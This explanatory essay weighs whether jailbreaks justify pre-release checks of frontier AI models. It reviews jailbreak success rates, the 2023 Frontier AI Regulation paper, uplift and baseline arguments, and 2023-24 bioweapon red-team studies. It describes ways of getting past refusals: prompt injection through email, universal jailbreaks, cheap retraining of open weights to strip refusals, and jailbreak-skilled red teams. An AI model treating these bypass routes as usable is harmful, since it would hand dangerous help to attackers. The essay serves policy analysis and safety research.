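# Do jailbreaks justify checking AI models before release? Bypassed refusals, real hazard and the evidence

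## The 2023 case for checking AI models before release

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models by training them on very large bodies of text, mostly to predict the next word or fragment of a word. These models can translate, write software and answer university-level biology questions, and developers can adapt a single model to many products. Researchers call them foundation models. A frontier model is a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Since 2023, governments, companies and researchers have argued over whether developers should have to pass a check before releasing such a model. One argument for a check is that users can get round the measures that keep a released model from helping with harm.

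### Safeguards, jailbreaks and gates

A model trained only to predict text has no built-in tendency to turn down dangerous requests, so developers train one in. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training shifts the model towards the kind they rated highly. Developers also attack their own models and then train them to decline the requests that got through. The resulting tendency to decline harmful requests is called refusal, and the training does not guarantee that a model will refuse every time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a research synthesis with advisers from 30 countries, point out that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, and that developers still find it hard to specify the behaviour they want precisely enough for it to hold across all the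 ways people use a model.

Refusal is one of several safeguards, or measures that keep a deployed model from helping people cause harm. Developers can also filter hazardous material out of the training data and use separate programs called classifiers to screen what users type and what the model answers. They can monitor accounts for abuse, ban offenders, and limit risky functions to vetted customers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also counts evaluation before deployment as a safeguard, because the results shape the release conditions and the design of the other measures. Developers combine these safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses.

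A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Nobody has yet built a frontier model that resists all jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of government testing, in which testers found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system they examined. These included universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful request categories. Jailbreaking has become harder for at least some models and some kinds of request. The Institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In November 2026 the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the AI testing company Gray Swan, put the chance of breaking the biological safeguards of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in one attempt at 6.2%, and the chance of breaking the chemical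 safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%. Attackers can try more than once, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes their overall success rate as high. All of these findings concern how often safeguards fail. The later dispute is largely about how much an attacker would gain from the answer, which they don't measure.

A pre-deployment gate is a rule that requires an assessment before a developer releases a model and gives someone the power to delay, restrict or block the release. Without that power, the assessment amounts to a reporting duty. Medicines face this kind of gate, since a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until it has been tested. For AI models, the assessor might be the developer, an outside auditor or a public authority.

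### Three problems that compound one another

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a prominent early case for checking AI models before release. The white paper first appeared on 6 July 2023 and was revised that November. Its 24 authors came from universities, research institutes, a law firm and AI companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. They note that not every author endorses every claim.

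Most existing and proposed AI rules at the time regulated AI according to where it was used, such as in policing or critical infrastructure. Anderljung and colleagues argue that such rules will miss part of the danger from frontier models, for three kinds of reasons.

Anderljung and colleagues call one of these the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. As developers add computing power, parameters and data, a model's average error on its training task falls smoothly, but particular skills are less predictable. Modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi all seemed to appear abruptly once models passed a certain size. Critics had called such jumps an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring. Anderljung and colleagues answer in an appendix that all-or-nothing results, such as whether a self-driving car crashes, are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which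 smoother measure would predict them. Capabilities also grow after release, as customers retrain a model on their own data, connect it to search engines and other tools, or discover that it performs better when asked to reason step by step. No developer can test for every task in advance. They therefore conclude that regulation without sufficient testing before deployment may fail to prevent severe risks. This is their most direct argument for checking models before release, and it does not rely on jailbreaks.

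Anderljung and colleagues discuss jailbreaks under the Deployment Safety Problem, the claim that it is hard to reliably prevent a deployed model from causing harm. The half-page passage is more cautious than its heading. They begin with the general difficulty of specifying what a model should do and getting it to comply. They then grant that training a model to reject harmful instructions can work well, but add that adversarial users have found ways round it "in some cases". They give examples of prompt injection, where the user is the victim of an attacker who hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email, and of jailbreaking proper, where the user is the attacker. They acknowledge progress on both but write that it is unclear whether developers will be able to reliably prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities in new situations. They give no failure rate and no estimate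 of what anyone gained from a successful jailbreak.

Anderljung, Schuett and Trager omit the qualifier "in some cases" in a summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, writing that built-in refusals "have proved circumventable". Later evidence from the UK AI Security Institute supports this blunter wording, but "in some cases" is fairer as a description of the 2023 argument.

The same passage raises a second problem, separate from jailbreaks. Whether an output does harm may depend almost entirely on context that nobody can see while developing the model. Anderljung and colleagues note that a company may use copywriting for internal messages and a propagandist may use it for disinformation, and that an altered photograph may be art with the subject's consent but harassment without it. A model can decide whether to refuse only from the information it receives. If someone pursues a harmful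 project through a series of ordinary-looking requests, perfect resistance to jailbreaks would not help, and tightening refusals enough to catch those requests would also turn away legitimate users. The paper cites earlier work that named this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

The paper's case for the Proliferation Problem starts with cost. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create but vastly less to run, so far more people could misuse a frontier model than could build one. Capabilities spread when developers publish a model's parameters or competitors reproduce its results (commonly within one to two years, by the paper's estimate), and thieves may also steal the files, possibly before release. The paper's best-known example is LLaMA, a language model that Meta shared with approved researchers in February 2023. Within a week, users had posted its parameters on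 several websites. The gap between the leading closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has since narrowed to between four and eight months, according to external data that the UK AI Security Institute cites.

Much of the argument's force comes from how these difficulties interact. If a developer does not know everything its model can do, its safeguards have to cover dangers it has not identified, which makes them harder to build. The developer may also learn that a model needed protection only after publishing it or losing it to a thief. A company that serves a model from its own computers can patch a jailbreak, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can do none of this once the model has proliferated to other people's machines, where whoever holds a copy can remove the refusals without needing a jailbreak. Bengio and colleagues report that retraining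 on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques designed to make open-weight models resist harmful modification. An error made at release may therefore be permanent, which is the main reason to check models before release rather than after.

### "Could" and "do"

Anderljung and colleagues explicitly apply the term "frontier model" to models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, not only to those that *do*. The later dispute depends on this choice. They define the term this way because many of the measures they propose apply before anyone knows what a model can do. A rule that covered only models with proven dangerous capabilities could not require the tests needed to prove them.

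The paper acknowledges that foundation models then in use "do not yet appear to possess dangerous capabilities" as severe as those it addresses, and an appendix repeats the point for every broadly capable model to that date. A footnote does describe weapons-related capabilities as starting to emerge, but one of its examples is a narrow drug-discovery system, a type of model that the paper's definition excludes. The case for regulation therefore rested on a forecast about the next generation of models. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call the probability that those models would have such capabilities "ambiguous", but still high enough to warrant targeted regulation.

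A legal definition based on what a model "could" do needs a test. The simplest one proposed is the amount of computation used in training, with 10^26 operations as an example threshold. Anderljung and colleagues estimate that training at that scale would have cost about $100 million or more. Computation is easy to measure and tracks general ability, but it is a rough guide to danger, and they expect any definition to include some harmless models. Some in the group would have preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any development that pushes the limit of general capability.

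They also write that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk of harm compared with what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, an assessor should compare the model's help with what those instructions provide. The authors had therefore already accepted, in principle, the objection that a bypass matters only when the model behind it adds danger.

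Some developers have since moved from saying that a model could have a dangerous capability towards saying that it does. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added protections to new models because internal tests could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. Those tests left the capability possible but unconfirmed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* went further on cybersecurity in September 2026, reporting the company's judgement that its Astra model meets its Critical threshold. A model at that threshold can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

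### What developers would have to do

Anderljung and colleagues propose four safety standards. Developers would assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, which includes how well its refusals withstand deliberate attack. Outside experts would also examine the model and be given enough access and time to do so. The conditions of release would depend on the assessed risk, under a set protocol. After release, the developer would monitor the model, repeat a lighter assessment at regular intervals (every three months, for example) and remain able to withdraw it quickly. The authors also propose some stricter practices for frontier models, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between successive models and protecting the parameters against theft.

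The release protocol is where the proposal becomes a gate. It sorts models into four levels.

| Assessed risk | Example | Condition of release |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for later enhancements | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions under frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Limits on passing the parameters to high-risk parties; careful monitoring, for instance for 12 months |
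| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps develop vaccines but could also help someone defeat them | Strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users, and rigorous tests of whether they work |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reduce with enough confidence | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture unaided | No release; the developer secures the model and considers deleting it |

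Anderljung and colleagues describe enforcement options of increasing strictness. Companies could certify themselves against common standards, which they think would be useful but insufficient. A supervisory authority could investigate, publish violations, impose fines and, in serious cases, shut a company out of the market. Under the strictest option, a developer would need a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, similar to licensing in aviation, banking and medicines. Anderljung and colleagues consider extending the licence to development, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally long before selling them. All of these options require a regulator that knows what developers are doing, so the proposal also includes disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

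The authors did not call for licensing the models of 2023. They thought licensing suited only the highest-risk activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and weaker tools seem inadequate. Requiring licences for existing models might have imposed burdens out of proportion to the risk, but they considered the assessments suitable for those models too. Their stated doubts include how dangerous future models will be and how soon, how well anyone can identify risks in advance, and whether licensing would entrench the largest companies. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager call suspicion of industry bias "healthy", given that several authors worked for such companies.

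### What jailbreakability contributes

Jailbreakability means how easily and how fully users can bypass a model's safeguards. The 2023 argument uses it to rebut developers who might concede that a model has a dangerous capability but say that release is safe because the model refuses to use it. If users can get past the refusals, that defence fails, and an assessor has to assume that at least some of them will obtain whatever the model can provide. The assessor must then examine the underlying capability as well as the model's behaviour in ordinary use. Jailbreakability changes only one decision in the release protocol. A model that could help someone defeat vaccines may be released with safeguards only if those safeguards hold.

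The elementary-school chatbot stays in the same row of the table however many jailbreaks are published, because it poses no severe risk with or without its refusals. A successful jailbreak is evidence about the safeguard, not about whether the model behind it can do serious damage.

There would still be a case for checking models before release even if someone invented a refusal that nobody could bypass. The model might have capabilities that its developer had missed, thieves could copy it, and a harmless-looking request could serve a harmful end. Where a hazard exists, jailbreaks strengthen the case by showing that the developer cannot count on containing it. But showing that the hazard exists takes separate evidence, which Anderljung and colleagues did not claim to have for the models of 2023.

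## The objection: a bypass matters only if the model adds danger

Critics of the 2023 case object that a failed safeguard does not prove a hazard. If a jailbroken model gives a would-be attacker no more help than a search engine, they argue, the jailbreak leaves the public as safe as before. Assessing this argument requires distinguishing four terms that discussions of "dangerous AI" often confuse.

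### Hazard, uplift and marginal risk

A model's hazard is what it could contribute to serious harm without safeguards. Uplift is how much better a person can do something with the model than with a stated baseline, which is the set of tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine or other AI models. Uplift therefore varies with the user and the baseline. A model may greatly help a novice but not a specialist, or offer a lot more than a public library but nothing beyond a rival company's chatbot. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what the baseline already makes possible. It depends on uplift, but also on how many people attempt an attack, how much harm a successful attack does and what defences are in place.

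Jailbreakability is separate from all of these. The elementary-school chatbot is harmless however easily people jailbreak it. A model that could guide a novice through making a weapon is highly hazardous even if its safeguards never fail, though its marginal risk stays low while they hold. If attackers can already use an equally capable model, the hazard is unchanged but the marginal risk is small, however often people jailbreak the new model.

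### The argument in four premises

The objection runs as follows:

1. A jailbreak exposes only what the model can already do.
2. What it exposes matters for public safety only if it exceeds what the attacker could get otherwise.
3. Studies have found little or no such excess.
4. The misuse observed so far has been mild.

Therefore, jailbreakability alone does not justify a pre-deployment gate.

The objection's conclusion follows from its first two premises alone. If a bypass only releases ability the model already has, and that ability matters only where it exceeds the alternatives, a high bypass rate cannot show danger by itself. The appeals to studies and to the record of misuse support the stronger claim that nobody has found the danger a pre-release check is meant to stop. Both are empirical claims about particular models at particular dates, so they could be false of a more capable model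 even though the conclusion would still follow from the first two premises.

The objection is right, within limits, that a jailbreak changes whether a model answers without giving it new abilities. Retraining is different, because someone who has a model's parameters can add abilities as well as remove refusals. A model's existing abilities also include the unexpected capabilities that worried Anderljung and colleagues, so a jailbreak may expose more than the developer knows about.

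### A formula for added harm

A simple formula shows how jailbreakability and uplift combine. Suppose that N people attempt a certain kind of attack. Using only the baseline, each has a probability p_s of success. With the model's full help, the probability is p_m. Each person gets past the model's safeguards with probability b, and otherwise falls back on the baseline. An attempt then succeeds with probability b × p_m + (1 − b) × p_s. Subtracting p_s, the chance without the model, leaves b × (p_m − p_s). Multiplying by the number of attempts and by S, the harm per success, gives:

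**added harm = N × b × (p_m − p_s) × S**

Here b is jailbreakability, p_m − p_s is uplift, S is severity, and the whole product is the marginal risk. The numbers in this table are invented, with N set at 100.

| Success with baseline (p_s) | Success with model (p_m) | Chance of bypass (b) | Expected successes | Successes the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 |
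| 1% | 2% | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The objection is correct that b makes no difference when the model is no better than the baseline. But when the model doubles the chance of success, b makes a ninefold difference. An assessor can then use evidence about jailbreaks to determine how much of the uplift will reach attackers.

Whether an excess counts as "little" depends on how severe the harm is. Suppose the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.01%, a difference far too small for any practical experiment to detect. If b is 0.9, the model adds 0.009 successes per 100 attempts. That is 0.09 expected deaths if each success kills ten people, and 9,000 if each kills a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from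 shark attacks.

Researchers have built more detailed versions of the same subtraction. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of an attack scenario without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covers nine attack scenarios, from phishing to state espionage. The baseline is a world with no significant use of AI, and the marginal risk is the risk added when every attacker in the scenario uses AI fully, which roughly amounts to setting b at 1.

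Among other simplifications, the short formula holds N fixed, although a model might draw in people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model and a search engine both give a 1% chance of success, but the model makes the project look feasible to 50 newcomers who would give up if it refused. These newcomers add 0.45 expected successes when b is 0.9 and 0.05 when b is 0.1. How easily the model can be jailbroken then matters even though it gives no better help than a search engine, so this case is an exception to the second premise.

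The formula also holds S fixed, although a model might make an attack worse rather than more likely to succeed. Its single figure for uplift averages over novices and trained specialists, whose gains may differ widely. The formula counts only harm, but a regulator deciding on a release would also have to weigh the model's benefits.

### Marginal risk in the debate over open models

Much of the current vocabulary comes from a dispute over open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much these models add to the risk of deliberate misuse already posed by closed models or older technology such as web search. The 25 authors came from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Meta and the model host Hugging Face. They complained that researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. For example,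 one group had shown that open models could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause pandemics, and others replied that the information was already on the internet.

Their remedy is a six-step framework adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They tried it on two kinds of misuse: automated searches for software vulnerabilities, and sexual images of real people altered without their consent.

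| Step | Finding software vulnerabilities | Altered sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat, the attackers and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups and state-backed teams | Individuals and online groups targeting acquaintances or public figures |
| Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools for finding flaws | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
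| Describe the existing defences | Layered security, patching and rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms can remove images, but the software is widespread |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | The authors know of no successful malicious use | Non-experts can now make images of a chosen person; real victims exist |
| Judge how easily society can defend against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Models run on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread is not feasible |
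| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their advantage as models improve | Misuse of models already released will continue |
| **Verdict in early 2024** | **Low marginal risk** | **Considerable marginal risk** |

The models are open in both cases and have equally weak safeguards, so the verdicts differ because of how much danger the models add and whether anyone can defend against it. The cybersecurity verdict also shows that such a finding can quickly become outdated. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. OpenAI's 2026 judgement that its Astra model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems weakens that assumption, although defenders can use the same skill.

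Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They stress that this does not make those studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show increased risk. They conclude that the research was too thin to characterise marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. That is weaker than the objection's third premise, because a lack of measurements does not show that researchers looked for added risk and found little. In early 2024, the evidence for little added risk came chiefly from two studies of access to biological information. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

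Under this framework, an assessor can compare open release with a more restricted one, such as access through a company's own servers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the restricted release is safe, because its safeguards can fail. If people can get past a closed model's refusals, publishing its parameters adds less danger. Jailbreaks, which Anderljung and colleagues had used as evidence for controls on all frontier models, thus became a reason not to single out open ones.

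The framework offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, does not cover dangers that nobody has thought of, and cannot make developers and online platforms act together. Its authors state these limits themselves and say that it is not a complete method for deciding on releases.

### Safety outside the model

A few weeks later, two of the same authors took the argument further in *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024). They start from a difficulty that Anderljung and colleagues had also raised, that harm can depend on context the model doesn't have. They conclude that most questions about misuse can't be answered by looking at the model alone. A phishing email, for example, may only ask someone to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the attacker never has to give the model.

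On biological weapons, they similarly argue that information about pathogens is easy to find, and that the hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cultures safely and spreading the result. Most questions a person would ask are about general biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be certain of never helping. On disinformation, they cite research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content. A propagandist, like the attackers in the other two examples, therefore needs no jailbreak, because they could ask for accurate summaries of the news and add the misleading context afterwards.

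Narayanan and Kapoor still see a use for testing, but they think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to find out what the best models newly allow attackers to do, early enough for defenders to prepare. They say outsiders should lead this work because developers have a reason not to look. A developer that finds a dangerous ability it cannot remove must either hold the model back or admit to releasing it anyway. In their view, the main defences belong where attacks land, such as in email scanners, and closed models have an advantage because their owners can review accounts for signs of abuse. They make exceptions for some content, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce whatever the context.

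*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts many of these points but rejects the general rule. Some measures work best inside the model and others around it, and choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. In the biological example, if the practical steps are what stop an attacker, finding out whether a model helps with them requires testing the model.

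*Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones*, an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar, applies the objection directly to bypassed refusals. They credit refusal training with stopping chatbots from insulting unsuspecting users and with deterring casual troublemakers. But they call its failure against skilled, well-funded adversaries "irrelevant", because a government can train its own model and a scammer with a small budget can pay someone to strip the refusals from an open one. They compare a chatbot's refusals to content moderation on social media, where single failures usually do little damage, rather than to software security, where one failure can be catastrophic. They add that the comparison may no longer hold once AI systems act more autonomously.

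This argument depends on the attacker's alternative to a jailbroken model. For fraud and disinformation, Narayanan and colleagues reason that existing open models are good enough, so jailbreaking a better closed model adds almost nothing. For governments, the alternative is a model of their own. They leave open the case of an attacker who needs the best available model and cannot build one. If such a person could do serious harm with a frontier model but not with an older open one, p_m exceeds p_s and the failure of refusals is relevant.

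### Search engine or everything available?

The premise that a bypass matters only if it adds to "what the attacker could get otherwise" therefore needs a specified baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several candidates: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, a company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) reduce the choice to a pre-AI baseline, which excludes modern AI systems (for instance, by assuming only the technology of 2023), and a post-AI baseline, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which they used.

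Published company policies measure added danger against different baselines. According to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, Microsoft counted open-weight models among existing tools, while Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments. Meta asked whether a model enabled outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, did not. Its framework reserved the "critical" rating for a model without which a given catastrophe would not occur. Read literally, that rule could let two equally dangerous models avoid the rating, because either one could enable the catastrophe without the other.

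The right baseline depends on the question. A company or regulator deciding on one release needs to know what will change if the model stays off the market, so the baseline should include other AI models an attacker could use. Comparing the new model with a search engine alone would count help that people can already get elsewhere as added danger. Someone who wants to know whether AI as a whole has made an attack too easy needs a baseline without AI. A report that a model adds "no significant uplift" can therefore be true on one baseline and false on the other.

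A rival model also belongs in the baseline only to the extent that attackers can get help from it, which they cannot do if its safeguards hold. The baseline therefore depends on how easily people can jailbreak rival models, so jailbreakability is still part of the calculation even under this objection.

### The ratchet

If a regulator compares each new model only with the best tool already available, small increases in risk can add up. Frontier Model Forum describes this pattern as "risk creep". In an invented example, a regulator approves any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the best tool already available. A search engine gives attackers a 1% chance, and five models arrive in turn, each adding 0.2 points. Attackers always get past the safeguards. All five models pass, and the chance of success rises to 2%. If the regulator had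 compared every model with the search engine, it would have rejected the second.

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, points out that a developer could exploit such a rule by advancing at the same pace in smaller steps, which shrinks the marginal risk of each release. Small increases from several developers also add up. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with other models as one useful measure, but calls relying on it for successive open-weight releases a "slippery slope".

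The same thing can happen without successive releases. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, each of which raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and attackers get past each model's safeguards 90% of the time, independently of the other. An attacker who fails to get past one model's safeguards can try the other model. Either company can correctly calculate that its own model adds only 0.09 expected successes per 100 attempts, even though the two models together add 0.99. If the second company tightened its safeguards until only 10% of attackers got through, the first company's model would add 0.81. Under a post-AI baseline, poor safeguards across the industry therefore make each company's own poor safeguards look harmless.

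Williams and colleagues offer a legal analogy. A worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each owner can say that protecting the worker at their mine would not have prevented the disease. Some courts would still hold every owner liable.

### Replies to the ratchet worry

Defenders of a moving baseline answer that a fixed one ignores current conditions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI, and that a developer held to a 2023 standard could fall behind less careful rivals. If attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, the careful developer loses sales without making the public much safer.

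Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on this reasoning. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it says this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic still uses fixed baselines too. In defining one threshold for biological and chemical weapons, it gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of a baseline.

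The reply has force where an equivalent model is available to the attackers in question. According to Williams and colleagues, this requires that attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths that an attacker can combine. A company must also judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to assess its own. Williams and colleagues found that at least six developers' frameworks allowed for some form of comparison with competitors. To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI's framework required the company to confirm that overall risk did not meaningfully rise, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

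Those conditions limit how far one company can lower its standards, but they do not limit the total risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include their competitors' future models in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Using both baselines deals with much of this. An assessor can use the attacker's present alternatives to estimate what one release will change, and a fixed date to track how much total risk has changed. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they are using and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Neither step establishes what level is unacceptable, or who decides. European transport regulation requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so it does not allow small increases to accumulate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and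 colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that in American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

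## The 2024 studies of AI help with biological threats

An experiment can show that a model adds little or no danger only if it compares people who have the model with people who don't. The first experiments on AI and biological weapons didn't make this comparison. In January 2024, OpenAI and the American research organisation RAND each published an experiment that did. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from the models, so critics of pre-release checks could cite them as evidence that jailbreaks give attackers little of value.

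### Two studies without an internet-only group

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-hour class exercise at MIT. Three groups of three or four people with no relevant scientific background asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. Two groups used jailbreaks from the internet to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models will make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once scientists credibly identify such agents. Partly because refusals had failed, they recommended that outside specialists evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release.

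The students could also use search engines on their own devices, and no group worked without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbots added. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise rather than a rigorous experiment, and they acknowledge that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic.

Two of the same researchers, with new colleagues, then ran a hackathon, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The 17 participants, whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate level, openly declared a malicious purpose and used two versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to try to learn how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. The standard version almost always refused overtly malicious requests. Other developers had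 spent about $200 retraining the second version to remove its refusals, and it nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, some participants had collected much of the key information. Nobody had all of it, although one came very close.

This design compares a model that refuses with one that doesn't, so it shows how much information the refusals blocked and that anyone with the parameters could cheaply remove the refusals. It doesn't show whether the participants would have done worse with a search engine. Gopal and colleagues answer that they never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argue that models make complex material easier to understand, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". If so, a model might increase the number of people who attempt an attack, even if it gives them no new information. The hackathon did not test that either, and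 the paper's main conclusion concerns future models.

An anonymous blogger, 1a3orn, criticized both papers in *Propaganda or Science*, a forum post from late 2023. Several AI researchers shared it, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. The post traces the biological citations in a GovAI policy paper on open-weight models and applies two tests to them. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that a model provides information people can't easily get by other means. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that people are kept from making biological weapons by a lack of information, rather than a lack of materials, equipment or skill. In 1a3orn's view, none of the cited work met both tests, and much of it led back to the MIT class exercise.

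1a3orn illustrated what the argument about ease lacked by imagining a world in which internet search arrived only in 2020. Researchers there could warn, in almost the same words as Gopal and colleagues, that search engines simplify information for non-experts, but few people would accept that as a reason to ban them. A co-author of the hackathon paper conceded in reply that a search-engine control would have made the study more rigorous, and that without one the study does not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future models would.

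The post's criticism of the experiments is sound, but its broader charge that the policy paper was closer to propaganda than to science is less well supported. As a commenter pointed out, the paper explicitly states in a footnote that it is not claiming existing models were already too risky. The lack of a control group also doesn't show that models offer no advantage over search.

### RAND's planning exercise

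Mouton, Lucas and Guest made the missing comparison in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. They ran a red-team exercise, in which researchers play attackers. Twelve three-person teams each had to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios. The scenarios specified the attackers' aims, target and resources, and the attackers ranged from a doomsday cult to a private military company.

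For each scenario, one team had only the internet, a second had the internet and a language model labelled LLM A, and a third had the internet and a different model, LLM B. Teams were assigned to these conditions at random. The study does not name the models, which dated from summer 2023. The suggested team was a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone experienced with language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. They could use only English-language sources and could not use print material or the dark web. Every team, including those without a model, received a two-page introduction to using an AI assistant, which included advice on jailbreaking.

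Four biology experts judged whether the biology in each plan would work, and four security experts judged whether the operation would. They scored the plans from 1 to 9, with 1 to 3 meaning untenable, 4 to 6 problematic, and 7 to 9 satisfactory. They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and submitted final scores.

Mouton and colleagues calculated a viability score by multiplying the two judgements and taking the square root. This penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and very weak in the other. A plan with scores of 5 and 1 gets about 2.2, while one with two scores of 3 gets 3.0.

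| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| **Average** | **3.52** | **3.64** | **2.96** |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, which is 0.22 points below the four without. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Neither model differed significantly from the internet alone when tested separately. The largest favourable difference was in the operational scores, where teams with LLM A averaged 0.88 points more than the internet-only teams (p = 0.14). The same teams did worse on biology. No plan reached the satisfactory range.

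The exercise also included three extra teams, all using a model in the third scenario. Two "crimson" teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. The one using LLM A scored 2.12 and the one using LLM B scored 1.25, the third-lowest and lowest scores of all 15 plans. Having a model didn't make up for their lack of knowledge, but no similar team worked without one, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse on their own.

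RAND added the third team, called the "black" cell, after other teams had struggled to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking but had no background in biology or operations, and they achieved the highest score of all, 5.24. Based on chat logs and interviews, Mouton and colleagues attribute the team's biology score mainly to careful reading of academic papers, and found that it had not relied on the model or on jailbreaks for the central tactics of its plan. The team's overall score is also not strictly comparable with the others, because only four experts assessed the plan and it did not go through the discussion stage, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers conclude that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model.

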